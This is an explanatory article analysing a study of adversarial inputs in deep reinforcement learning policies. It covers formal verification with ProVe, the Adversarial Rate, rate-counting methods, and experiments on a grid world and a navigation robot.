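# Davide Corsi's analysis of adversarial inputs in deep reinforcement learning

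## The study, its authors and its two test environments

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error. The network takes in what an agent (such as a robot or a dot in a simulation) observes and returns the agent's next action. Training adjusts the network to maximize the agent's reward, and researchers call the trained network a policy. They usually judge a policy by running it many times and counting the failures. In "Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning", Davide Corsi, Guy Amir, Guy Katz and Alessandro Farinelli ask whether a policy that never fails in testing can still have inputs that make it fail, and if so, how many.

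They study the question with formal verification, which proves statements about a network for every input in a range instead of testing inputs one at a time. Their main measure, the Adversarial Rate, is the percentage of a checked input range on which a policy picks a forbidden action. They compute it with a tool called ProVe for small policies that steer an agent around obstacles.

Bad inputs might survive training because rare disasters hardly change an agent's average results. Landers and Doryab (2023) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* that the agent's goal is to maximise its expected return, which is the average sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and a collision earns −1. Ignoring discounting, a policy that crashes in one run out of 100,000 then scores only 0.00002 less per run than a policy that always succeeds. Neither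 the training algorithm nor a test of a few hundred runs is likely to detect the difference.

### Corsi and the history of the paper

Corsi did his PhD in computer science at the University of Verona from October 2019 to May 2023, with Farinelli as adviser. In 2022 he spent some months visiting Katz's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which works on Marabou, a verification engine for neural networks. Corsi describes the visit as a chance to learn more about verification and combine it with his earlier work on robots. The paper came out of that connection, with Corsi doing his part of the work at Verona and Amir doing his at the Hebrew University. In early 2024 Corsi moved to the University of California, Irvine, as a postdoctoral researcher in Roy Fox's laboratory. His home page, whose newest entry dates from July 2025, lists that as his post.

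On the same page, Corsi writes of working on "both sides of safety". The first is training-time methods such as constrained reinforcement learning, which builds limits on unsafe behaviour into training. The second is formal verification of the finished network. In *Resume*, he presents the two as parts of a "unified process" for building trustworthy agents.

The border between training-time methods and verification is not quite fixed. Corsi's home page lists shields, separate components that replace a policy's action when it would break a safety rule, among the training-time methods. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a talk at Irvine, Corsi (2025) put shielding alongside verification, as a way of adding formal guarantees. The study of adversarial inputs belongs with verification either way, since its authors train policies with ordinary algorithms and then examine the trained policies.

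The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2024. AISoLA 2025, a conference on the gap between AI and its practical use, accepted it in the summer of 2025, and a revised version was on arXiv by May 2026. The two versions differ most in what the authors claim is new. In 2024 they presented the Adversarial Rate as a novel metric. In the revision they call it an adaptation of the Violation Rate, which Corsi, Enrico Marchesini and Farinelli introduced with ProVe in 2021. They now describe their main contribution as a framework for evaluating how adversarial inputs affect policies, "rather than a new verification tool per se". The revised description is fairer, because the 2021 metric already measured how much of an input range was unsafe.

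It is less clear whether a proceedings version has been published. AISoLA offered two routes, one for papers to appear in a volume at the conference and one for presentations with papers to follow. Springer has since published a volume of selected papers, Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2026). In *Formal Methods for Intersymbolic AI*, ter Beek, Dubslaff and Schaefer (2025) also told speakers in their conference track to expect a post-proceedings volume. Corsi's announcement of the acceptance does not specify a route, so the paper's place in either volume is unconfirmed, and the revised preprint is the text to cite.

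### Policies and verification queries

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights and adds the results together, usually with a constant. In the hidden layers, between input and output, the basic networks in this study then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Corsi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that turns the input [2, -1] into the output 11. Many sets of weights would do that. Suppose, for example, that there are two hidden neurons:

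- The first computes 4 times the first input minus 3 times the second, which gives 8 + 3 = 11. ReLU leaves it at 11.
- The second computes the first input plus 5 times the second, which gives 2 - 5 = -3. ReLU turns it into 0.

If the output neuron adds the first value to twice the second, the network returns 11. A policy works the same way but has more neurons. Its inputs are sensor readings and its outputs stand for actions.

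A verification query has three parts: a network N, a condition P on the input, and a condition Q that describes the forbidden output. The verifier searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that such an input exists, so the network can produce the forbidden output. UNSAT means that no input that satisfies P leads to that output.

The authors ask whether the output of their toy network is always below 10. The input can be any pair of numbers, and the forbidden output is 10 or more. The verifier returns SAT, which means that it found a violation, so the answer to the question is no. The input [2, -1] proves this because it produces 11.

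An UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing can do, but getting one takes a lot of computation. Each ReLU neuron either passes its number on or returns zero, and an exact verifier may have to consider the combinations of these states across the network. Landers and Doryab note that complete verification of such networks is NP-hard, meaning that with every known method, the worst-case effort grows steeply as networks get larger. Even 64 hidden neurons allow up to 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, about 18 billion billion, though practical verifiers rule out most of them early. The computation required probably helps explain why the policies in this study are tiny by current standards.

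A SAT answer has a different limitation. It shows that at least one bad input exists, but not whether bad inputs make up a tiny fraction of the range or a tenth of it. The authors therefore wanted a rate as well as a yes or no.

For a policy, the query comes from a safety property, which is a rule that forbids an output when the inputs meet a condition. One example is "If an obstacle is on the left, do not move left". Here P holds for every input in which the left sensor detects an obstacle, whatever the other inputs are, and Q holds when the policy chooses "left".

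### Jumping World

The first environment, which is the paper's running example, is a modified version of GridWorld, a standard family of simple test environments in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. The agent has to reach a target cell without entering any cell with an obstacle, and the obstacles change place at random with each run.

The policy has eight inputs. Two give the agent's position, two give the target's position, and four come from proximity sensors that read 0 or 1 depending on whether there is an obstacle in each direction. The agent can move left, right, up or down. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, giving it about 1,500 adjustable numbers if every neuron has the usual constant term. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, -1 for a collision, and -0.01 for every other step, to encourage the agent to take the shortest path. The authors trained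 these policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used DRL algorithm, on its standard settings because the task is easy for it.

Jumping World is suitable for verification partly because, by design, each action has a certain outcome. An agent that chooses "left" always ends up in the cell to the left. A collision can therefore happen only when the agent moves towards an obstacle that a sensor has just detected, so a short list of rules, one for each direction, covers every possible collision. If a verifier proves that a policy never breaks any of these rules, the policy cannot collide in Jumping World, a guarantee that few tasks allow.

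The second choice is noise. On a plain grid the position would take only a limited number of values, and one could simply try them all. The authors instead add a random error of up to 0.5 in either direction to both position coordinates at every step. The agent's true cell stays the same, but the numbers that reach the policy can fall anywhere within that cell, so the number of possible inputs is infinite. (The authors describe the noise as Gaussian and also give it this fixed range. A Gaussian has no outer limit, so presumably they cut it off at the edges.)

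The rules do not depend on the agent's position. An obstacle on the left makes "left" wrong wherever the agent is. A programmer could write the rules as four lines of code that check only the sensors. A trained network has no such separate check and instead adds the weighted position, sensor readings and target coordinates together, so the position could outweigh an obstacle signal in some parts of the grid.

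### Two senses of "adversarial input"

In most of the literature, an adversarial input is a slightly altered version of an ordinary one. Landers and Doryab give the example of an image classifier whose answer should stay the same when pixel brightness changes slightly. Formally, an input x is adversarial if it lies within a distance ε of a reference input x<sub>0</sub> with a known correct answer but receives a different answer.

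Corsi and colleagues introduce adversarial inputs as small perturbations that fool a model, but in their experiments an adversarial input is any point that meets a safety property's condition and makes the policy choose the forbidden action. This definition needs no reference input or ε, and it does not require the policy to behave well anywhere nearby.

In Jumping World the two senses are nearly the same. If the obstacle readings and the target are held fixed and the reference input is the centre of a cell, noise of up to 0.5 on each coordinate covers exactly that cell. The cells adjoin, so every position on the grid is a slightly disturbed reading of some cell's centre. Searching the whole grid is therefore the same as searching all small disturbances of all the centres, and any adversarial input found this way is a reading that the simulated sensor could produce.

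Unlike the usual definition, the study's definition also covers cases where the policy chooses the forbidden action at the centre of the cell, or throughout it. These are plain mistakes that require no perturbation, so the Adversarial Rate mixes fragility under noise with ordinary error. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to deploy the policy, since the agent hits the obstacle either way. It matters more when comparing the study's figures with results on image classifiers, where ε is typically small and the reference answer is correct.

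### Mapless Navigation

The second environment is closer to real robotics. A TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, has to reach a target in an arena without a map and without hitting anything. The authors include it to check whether their findings on the grid also hold in a harder task. The set-up draws on earlier work, including a 2023 paper on verifying robot navigation that Corsi wrote with Amir, Katz, Farinelli and others.

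| | Jumping World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 8: position (2), obstacle sensors (4), target (2) | 17: lidar readings (15), target (2) |
| Outputs | 4 separate actions | 2 continuous values, for speed and turning |
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 32 neurons | 2 layers of 64 neurons |
| Safety rules | Cover every possible collision | Cover selected situations |

The 15 readings come from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They run from left to right in steps of about 13 degrees and span roughly a half-circle. Each lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means the sensor detects no obstacle in that direction and 0 means the robot has hit one. The two remaining inputs give the target's position relative to the robot, as an angle and a distance. The policy returns two numbers between -1 and 1, one for forward speed and one for turning. Earlier versions of the task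 used a fixed set of moves. The authors preferred continuous control because it is more realistic, shows that their tools can handle it, and lets the same policy run directly on the physical robot.

As on the grid, the reward is 1 for reaching the target and -1 for a collision. On every other step, the reward is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the target, minus a very small penalty for the time taken. Moving away reduces the reward in the same proportion. The training algorithm needs this signal at every step because a success rate above 90% is hard to reach on this task, even with good algorithms.

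A short list of rules cannot cover every possible collision here, because the robot perceives only part of its surroundings, and a given speed and turn may be safe in one spot and dangerous in another that produces much the same readings. The authors therefore check a finite set of properties from earlier studies, such as "do not move in a direction where the lidar detects an obstacle". An UNSAT answer on all of them would prove that the policy never breaks those rules, but the robot could still crash in a situation that none of them describes.

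The two senses of "adversarial input" also differ in this environment. A rule about an obstacle on the left fixes a few lidar readings and may let the others vary widely, so two inputs that satisfy its condition can represent entirely different rooms rather than small disturbances of each other. Some combinations of 15 distances may match no room that the robot could enter. A violation in Mapless Navigation may therefore be an input that the robot would never meet, unlike a violation on the grid, which is always a reading that the noise could produce.

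## How the Adversarial Rate is computed and what it means

A safety rule covers infinitely many inputs, so ProVe examines them in boxes. A box sets a lowest and a highest value for every input. One box in Jumping World might contain every position within a certain cell, with an obstacle on the left and the target in a fixed place. Starting with the whole range that the rule covers, ProVe repeats these steps:

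1. It calculates a range for each output of the network that is sure to contain every value the output takes in the box.
2. It compares the ranges. The box is safe if some other action always scores higher than the forbidden one, and unsafe if the forbidden action always scores higher than all the others. If the ranges overlap too much to tell, the box is undecided.
3. It cuts each undecided box in two and returns to step 1 with the halves.
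4. It stops when no undecided boxes remain or when they reach a minimum size, ε.

For the robot, whose outputs are speeds instead of scores, ProVe can compare an output's range with a fixed limit.

### Input ranges and output ranges

ProVe uses interval propagation to pass a box, meaning a range for each input, through the network one layer at a time. If an input lies between l and u, multiplying it by a positive weight w gives a range from wl to wu. A negative weight swaps the two ends. For each neuron, ProVe adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and ReLU turns any negative end into zero. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − 3b lies between −3 and 2, and ReLU changes that range to [0, 2].

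The calculated range includes every true output, but it is often too wide. Suppose two neurons each pass on x, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. For x in [0, 1], however, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1], because it allows x to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other. In the revised study, Corsi and colleagues give an example in which the calculated range is [−5, 9]. This proves that the output never exceeds 10, but it does not show whether the output always stays below 5.

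Splitting helps because the excess shrinks with the box. On [0, 0.5], x − x gives [−0.5, 0.5], and after ten halvings the excess is about 0.001 in either direction. Splitting can also settle boxes in which different actions beat the forbidden one in different places. If "left" is forbidden, and "right" beats it in one half of a box and "up" beats it in the other, the whole box is safe, but ProVe may have to split the box to verify this.

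Some verifiers get tighter ranges by tracking how values depend on each other. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021), which introduced ProVe, uses the cruder arithmetic because a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once. On 15 standard properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ProVe took 1,163 seconds and Neurify, an established verifier, took 25,527. One property accounts for most of this 22-fold speedup. Without it, the speedup is about 7.5-fold. ProVe was slower than Neurify on four of the 15 properties.

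### A worked example

Take a policy with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two actions. The forbidden action scores 2·ReLU(2x − 1), and the safe action always scores 0.6. The forbidden action wins when x is above 0.65, so the true rate is 35%. ProVe would proceed as follows:

| Round | Box | Range of the forbidden score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | Safe |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Undecided |
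| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | Undecided |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Unsafe |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0 to 0.5 | Safe |
| 3 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | Unsafe |

After four rounds, 62.5% of the range is safe, 31.25% is unsafe and 6.25% is undecided. The true rate therefore lies between 31.25% and 37.5%, and each further round halves the gap.

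With one input, only one box per round stays undecided, but with more inputs the border between safe and unsafe is a line or surface that runs through many boxes. Corsi (2023) shows in his doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the worst-case number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At a precision of 0.01, there can be about 10,000 boxes with two inputs and about 10<sup>16</sup> with eight.

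ProVe's efficiency depends heavily on which input it cuts. Corsi compared cutting rules on a simplified version of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Always cutting the input with the widest range worked best. After 21 rounds, this rule needed over 90% less memory than the worst case, in which no box is settled before the maximum depth.

### The formula and the undecided boxes

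The Adversarial Rate is a ratio of volumes:

Adversarial Rate = 100% × (volume of inputs that meet the rule's condition and trigger the forbidden action) / (volume of inputs that meet the rule's condition)

The Adversarial Rate depends partly on its denominator, the size of the input range the rule covers. If the rule in the worked example covered only inputs from 0.5 to 1, the rate would be 70% instead of 35%, even though the policy and its bad inputs would be the same. Rates are therefore comparable only between policies checked on the same rule over the same range.

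The rate also depends on how ProVe counts boxes that are still undecided at ε, and the authors' descriptions seem to conflict on this. In the 2021 pseudocode, a box adds to the rate only if ProVe proves the whole box unsafe. If ProVe then dropped the undecided boxes, the example would give 31.25%, a lower limit. The revised study, however, describes ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, which would be consistent with counting undecided boxes as unsafe and reporting 37.5%, an upper limit.

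Corsi's thesis suggests another answer. ProVe rounds the ends of each box to multiples of ε, so the smallest boxes appear to be single points on a grid. Each action has one exact output at a single point, so none of these boxes is undecided. Corsi calls the result "a discretized but complete answer". This is the most likely reading because the pseudocode runs until no undecided boxes remain. With ε at 0.01, ProVe would find 35 bad values among the 101 on the grid, a rate of 34.7%.

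On that interpretation, a reported rate closely estimates the true volume but is not a strict upper or lower bound. The error comes from a layer about ε thick along the border of the unsafe region. It hardly affects a rate of 35%, but it could be a large part of a very small rate, and ProVe could entirely miss an unsafe strip narrower than ε. For their 2021 robot, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of the lidar, so the sensor could not return a reading between two grid points. In Jumping World, noise can put a reading anywhere, so strictly proving a 0% rate there requires a verifier that leaves no gaps, such as Marabou.

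### Counting violations

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use the name #DNN-Verification for the problem of counting all the inputs that violate a rule, rather than finding just one. The problem uses the same query as ordinary verification. To make the count finite, they treat inputs as having a fixed number of decimal places. The Violation Rate is this count divided by the number of inputs that the rule covers.

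The yes-or-no question is NP-complete because it is NP-hard and a proposed violation is quick to check. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are quick to check. It is at least as hard as the yes-or-no question, because anyone who knows the number of violations also knows whether there are any.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solution makes every clause true. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 when at least one term is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle is solved. If the rule forbids that output, each solution corresponds to one violation.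 A fast way to count violations would therefore also count the solutions to any such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Exact counting is slow even on small networks. Marzari and colleagues built an exact counter that uses a standard verifier to check whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If a box contains both, the counter cuts it in half. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, as in the basic Jumping World policy, the counter took between three and four hours with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five.

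### Estimating the rate

Marzari and colleagues therefore developed Counting-ProVe, which estimates the count by examining only a small part of the input range. It samples violations at random, cuts the range so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining range is small enough for an exact count, which the method multiplies by 2<sup>s</sup> to estimate the total.

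The estimate is right on average even if the cuts are uneven. Each violation has a one-in-two chance of surviving each cut, so on average a fraction 1/2<sup>s</sup> of them survive, and multiplying the number of survivors by 2<sup>s</sup> gives the right total on average. Uneven cuts only make individual estimates vary more. To get a reliable lower limit, Counting-ProVe divides each estimate by 2<sup>β</sup>, repeats the procedure t times and keeps the smallest result. Each reduced estimate has a probability of at most 2<sup>−β</sup> of being too high. The smallest is too high only if all t are, which has a probability of at most 2<sup>−βt</sup>.

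Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which makes the lower limit correct with a probability of at least 99.2%. They get an upper limit by counting safe inputs in the same way and subtracting the result from 100%. The upper limit has the same guarantee, so both limits hold with a probability of at least 98.4%. For one network with a true rate of 55.22%, the method returned a range of 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. It took five hours on a ten-input network and about four hours on each of the aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

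Counting-ProVe is weak when violations are rare. All 45 aircraft networks satisfy one of the standard properties, so their true rate is 0%, but Counting-ProVe gave ranges such as 0% to 2.26% and 0% to 2.88%. Much of this error comes from the safety factor, which multiplies the estimate of the safe share by about 0.986 when β is 0.02. Even if a policy is safe everywhere and every cut is perfectly even, the upper limit is 1.4%. Corsi and colleagues therefore used Counting-ProVe only for a preliminary estimate and checked any result below 1% with ProVe or Marabou, including all the Jumping World averages in their study.

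Counting-ProVe also does not show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe to locate them. ε-ProVe splits boxes as ProVe does, but instead of using interval propagation, it estimates a box's output range by running the network on n random inputs from the box and taking the lowest and highest outputs. This range can be narrower than the true one, whereas ProVe's can be wider.

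If all n samples are safe, then at least a fraction R of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − R<sup>n</sup>. For example, 4,603 safe samples give 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of a box is safe. Up to 0.1% may still be unsafe, which is about the typical Adversarial Rate in Jumping World. Sampling can therefore map large unsafe regions with little computation, but a policy with a rate that low could look entirely safe.

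Later methods also accept some uncertainty in exchange for speed. In *ProbVerNet* on GitHub, lmarza lists two successors from Marzari's group. PT-LiRPA (2025) uses samples to tighten the ranges a standard verifier calculates. RF-ProVe (2026) describes the inputs that satisfy a property with a compact set of boxes, and guarantees how much of the true region they cover and how large the error can be.

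### The aircraft test

In 2021, Corsi and colleagues tested whether a high rate indicates a dangerous policy by checking whether it goes with more collisions in aircraft collision avoidance. They chose six networks that all earned the maximum reward and used ProVe to check them against two rules, which forbid turning left when another aircraft is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right.

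| Violation Rate (approximate) | Collisions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.21% |
| 40% | 9.34% |
| 30% | 8.22% |
| 20% | 5.04% |
| 10% | 3.71% |
| 5% | 0.72% |

The Adversarial Rate and the estimated collisions fall together, although reward alone did not distinguish the networks. This is good evidence that the rate carries information about safety, but it is less direct than counting collisions in simulated flights, which the analysis did not do. It estimated collisions from disagreements between each network's actions and the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations. Both measures therefore reflect wrong choices in risky situations, so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

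The authors also picked the networks to span the range from 50% down to 4.8%, with one network at each level. Six widely spaced networks can show a trend, but not how well the rate separates policies that are close together. The ratio of collisions to the Violation Rate also varies between rows, at about 37% in the 10% row and about 14% in the 5% row. The lowest rate in the table is well above the rates in Jumping World, so the table cannot show whether a policy at 0.09% is more dangerous than one at 0.05%.

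A seventh network satisfied all 15 standard properties but had a collision figure of 0.56%, close to that of the network with a 5% Violation Rate. Corsi and colleagues take this as support for their two simple rules. The result also means a policy can pass every formal check and still make mistakes that no rule covers.

### Volume and probability

The 2021 paper calls the Violation Rate "an upper bound for the actual probability of failure". Its evidence is a pair of pictures from CartPole, one showing the states that the agent visited most often over 10,000 runs and the other showing the inputs that violate a rule. These states and inputs hardly overlap, so this agent failed less often than the volume of bad inputs would suggest.

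That is true of one agent, but not in general. The rate gives every part of the input range the same weight, but a policy visits some parts far more often than others. Suppose an unsafe region fills 0.1% of the range, but the policy spends 10% of its time there, perhaps because the region lies on the shortest route to the target. The rate is 0.1%, but the policy chooses the forbidden action 10% of the time. Marzari and colleagues state the claim more carefully, treating the rate as the probability of a violation for inputs drawn uniformly at random.

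Volume also depends on how the inputs are measured. If the sensor in the worked example reported x<sup>2</sup> instead of x and the policy acted the same way in every situation, the unsafe inputs would run from 0.4225 to 1. The rate would rise from 35% to about 58%, although the agent would be no more likely to fail.

Even when the rate matches the probability of a bad choice at each step, the risk over a whole run is higher. If the probability is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent, a run of 250 steps has a 22% chance of at least one bad choice. The revised study's robot results also fit poorly with treating the rate as an upper bound. In ordinary tests, two of the five policies trained with PPO had collision rates slightly above their Adversarial Rates, at 2% against 1.4% and 1% against 0.8%. These differences are within the reported spread, though, and the robot's rules do not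 cover every collision.

Bounding the probability of failure requires a different analysis that tracks the policy and its environment together. Some methods start from a set of initial states, compute which states could follow, and bound the probability that the agent stays safe over a limited number of steps. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) extended safety verification to runs of unlimited length. Such methods need a model of how the environment responds to each action, whereas ProVe needs only the network and a rule. A whole-run analysis might be practical for Jumping World, which has simple, known movement rules, but it would be much harder for a robot entering an unmapped room.

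## How many adversarial inputs the tested policies had

In their first experiment, Corsi and colleagues trained Jumping World policies from five seeds, the random numbers that set a network's starting weights. They saved five models per seed, each from a different point in training. They ran each of the 25 models for 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 actions per model by their count. No model collided during these runs, but ProVe found adversarial inputs for every seed.

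| Seed | Success Rate | Collision Rate | Adversarial Rate | Adversarial Collision Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1 ± 0.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 0.05% | 1.8 ± 0.3% |
| 2 | 91% | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1 ± 0.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 0% | 0.07% | 2.0 ± 0.1% |
| 4 | 94% | 0% | 0.06% | 1.1 ± 0.7% |

In the remaining 5 to 9% of runs, the agent went round in endless loops, which Corsi and his co-authors do not treat as a safety problem.

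To get the Adversarial Collision Rate, Corsi and his co-authors sampled points close to the violating inputs that ProVe returned and counted how often the agent collided there. The rise from 0% to about 2% confirms that the violations are real, because the simulated agent does hit obstacles near them, but it is weaker evidence about risk. Moves in Jumping World are deterministic, so an agent that starts exactly on an adversarial input always collides, and one would expect fewer collisions from starts further away. The paper doesn't report how far away the starts were or how many there were, so 2% could reflect a wide search around large unsafe regions or a narrow search around tiny ones.

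### What zero collisions proves

Corsi and his coauthors do not calculate how much a clean test of this size proves, but a rough estimate is possible. If the inputs for the 120,000 actions were drawn independently and uniformly from the range that ProVe checked, a model with an Adversarial Rate of 0.05% would hit about 60 adversarial inputs, and one with a rate of 0.09% would hit about 108. The chance of hitting none would be practically zero, so the test runs cannot have sampled that range evenly.

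One reason is that the safety rules cover only inputs with an obstacle next to the agent, and the agent spends part of each run in the open. This probably isn't a full explanation by itself. At a rate of 0.05%, the agent would have to take no more than about 6,000 of its 120,000 actions next to an obstacle to have at least a 5% chance of a clean record. The agent also visits some cells far more often than others, because it follows the routes it has learned. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make the general point that a policy has no fixed distribution of inputs, since its own actions affect which states it reaches.

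The absence of failures in 120,000 test actions puts an upper limit on the policy's failure rate under test conditions. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, puts the true failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence when n independent trials produce no failures. Here the limit is 0.0025% per action, 20 to 36 times lower than the Adversarial Rates. Both figures can be right, because the limit weights inputs by how often the agent met them and the Adversarial Rate does not. But the limit holds only for the same kinds of starts, obstacle layouts and noise as in the test. The rule also requires independent trials, and successive steps of one run are not independent.

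The figure of 120,000 actions may be much too high. A run ends when the agent reaches the target, and the maps of the arena show a grid of 8 by 8 cells. The target is therefore at most 14 moves away, not counting detours, and about five on average, so only the looping runs should last 200 steps or more. If 7% of the runs looped for 250 steps and the others took about five, a model performed only about 11,000 actions, most of them in loops that kept returning to the same cells. The rule of three would then give a limit of about 0.03%, not far below the Adversarial Rates. A clean record for one model would be much less surprising, although 25 clean records would still suggest that the agents rarely meet their adversarial inputs.

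Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification efficiently finds adversarial inputs that even extensive random sampling cannot find. This conflicts with their own violation rates if "random sampling" means drawing inputs at random from the checked range. At a rate of 0.05%, 6,000 such draws have a 95% chance of finding a violation, and a computer can run a network this small 6,000 times in well under a second. The method that failed in the experiment was running the policy and waiting for a crash. Verification is still necessary to prove a rate of exactly 0%.

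### Robot navigation with PPO and TD3

The authors repeated the comparison on Mapless Navigation with two training algorithms. PPO runs the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy. TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) trains two extra networks to predict an action's future reward, and uses the lower of their predictions in the training targets to limit overestimates. It then adjusts the policy towards actions that the first of these networks scores highly.

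| Algorithm and seed | Success Rate | Collision Rate | Adversarial Rate | Adversarial Collision Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 0 | 95% | 2% | 1.4% | 23 ± 4.3% |
| PPO, 1 | 94% | 1% | 1.9% | 17 ± 2.5% |
| PPO, 2 | 94% | 2% | 2.8% | 21 ± 3.4% |
| PPO, 3 | 98% | 1% | 2.1% | 20 ± 3.5% |
| PPO, 4 | 95% | 1% | 0.8% | 19 ± 2.4% |
| TD3, 0 | 98% | 2% | 6.5% | 34 ± 2.4% |
| TD3, 1 | 96% | 1% | 1.0% | 12 ± 1.3% |
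| TD3, 2 | 95% | 1% | 2.1% | 19 ± 2.1% |
| TD3, 3 | 98% | 1% | 4.5% | 26 ± 2.2% |

Near adversarial inputs, every model collided at least ten times as often as in ordinary tests. This result is more informative than the grid result because breaking a rule in this environment does not automatically cause a crash. Difficult starting positions alone do not explain the increase, since other models collided only 1 to 3% of the time when they started near the first PPO model's adversarial inputs.

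It is less clear whether a higher Adversarial Rate means a more dangerous robot. The four TD3 models rank in the same order by Adversarial Rate as by Adversarial Collision Rate, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. The five PPO models show almost no relationship between the two rates. The PPO model with the second-lowest Adversarial Rate has the highest Adversarial Collision Rate, but the PPO collision figures are so close together, given their spreads, that their order may mean little. Across all nine models, the two with Adversarial Rates above 4% also collided most near their adversarial inputs, while those below 3% follow no clear order. The Adversarial Rate can apparently identify a bad model but may not rank ordinary ones correctly.

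Ordinary testing would not have identified the two worst models. Both succeeded in 98% of runs, tied for the best score in the table, and their Collision Rates of 1 and 2% match those of the other models.

Corsi and colleagues take the TD3 results as support for the hypothesis that adversarial inputs do not depend on the training algorithm. The results show that the problem is not limited to PPO, but they cannot establish that the choice of algorithm makes no difference. The average Adversarial Rate is 3.5% for TD3 and 1.8% for PPO, and samples of four and five models are too small to tell whether that gap is real.

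Some of the robot's adversarial inputs may be combinations of lidar readings that no room could produce. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) address a similar problem in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with policies that have memory. Many conceivable memory states can never arise, so they train a classifier to recognise the states that the policy produces and measure violations only among states that the classifier accepts. A similar filter for lidar readings would show how much of a 6.5% Adversarial Rate the robot could ever encounter.

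### Network size

Corsi and his coauthors also trained networks of four sizes and, for each size, averaged the Adversarial Rates of the four best-performing models. In this table, 4×128 means four hidden layers of 128 neurons each.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Jumping World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 64 | 0.09 ± 0.04% | 1.69 ± 1.35% |
| 4×128 | 512 | 0.12 ± 0.01% | 2.14 ± 1.03% |
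| 4×256 | 1,024 | 0.17 ± 0.03% | 2.52 ± 1.58% |
| 6×256 | 1,536 | 0.20 ± 0.03% | 4.59 ± 0.73% |

(The authors describe the range as 32 to 528 hidden neurons, which does not match these sizes.)

The Adversarial Rate rises with each increase in network size in both environments, and Corsi and colleagues suggest that small networks may be preferable for safety-critical tasks. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gap between the smallest and largest networks is about four times its standard error in each environment, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is modest, though, since in Jumping World the largest network has about 225 times as many parameters as the smallest but little more than twice the Adversarial Rate.

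The steps in between are harder to interpret. Depth and width both increase from the first size to the second, while the next step changes only width and the last changes only depth. Width matters more on the grid, where doubling it adds 0.05 percentage points and the two extra layers add 0.03. Depth matters more for the robot, where the extra layers add 2.07 points and doubling the width adds 0.38, which is well within the spread.

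Batches of similar networks also differ by about as much as networks of neighbouring sizes do. The 2×32 networks average 0.09% in this experiment, but the five seeds in the first experiment average 0.07%, and the ReLU networks in the activation experiment, which apparently also have this design, average 0.05%. That range is wider than the difference between the 2×32 and 4×128 networks.

#### Could the verifier inflate the difference?

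ProVe calculates the range of a network's outputs layer by layer, a method that overestimates the true range by more as networks grow. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that the calculated range can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the true range does not grow. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, derive a formula for how the number of hidden neurons affects this overestimate in untrained two-layer networks without ReLU. By that formula, the true range is about 22% as wide as the calculated one with 32 hidden neurons and about 8% as wide with 256. They also found that training has little effect on this ratio unless it uses interval bounds, which PPO and TD3 do not.

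If ProVe counted undecided boxes as unsafe, looser ranges could give larger networks higher rates even if they made no more mistakes. But its pseudocode implies that it kept splitting boxes until none were undecided, in which case looser ranges would only make it slower. Separately, the robot's figures above 1% may be unconfirmed Counting-ProVe estimates.

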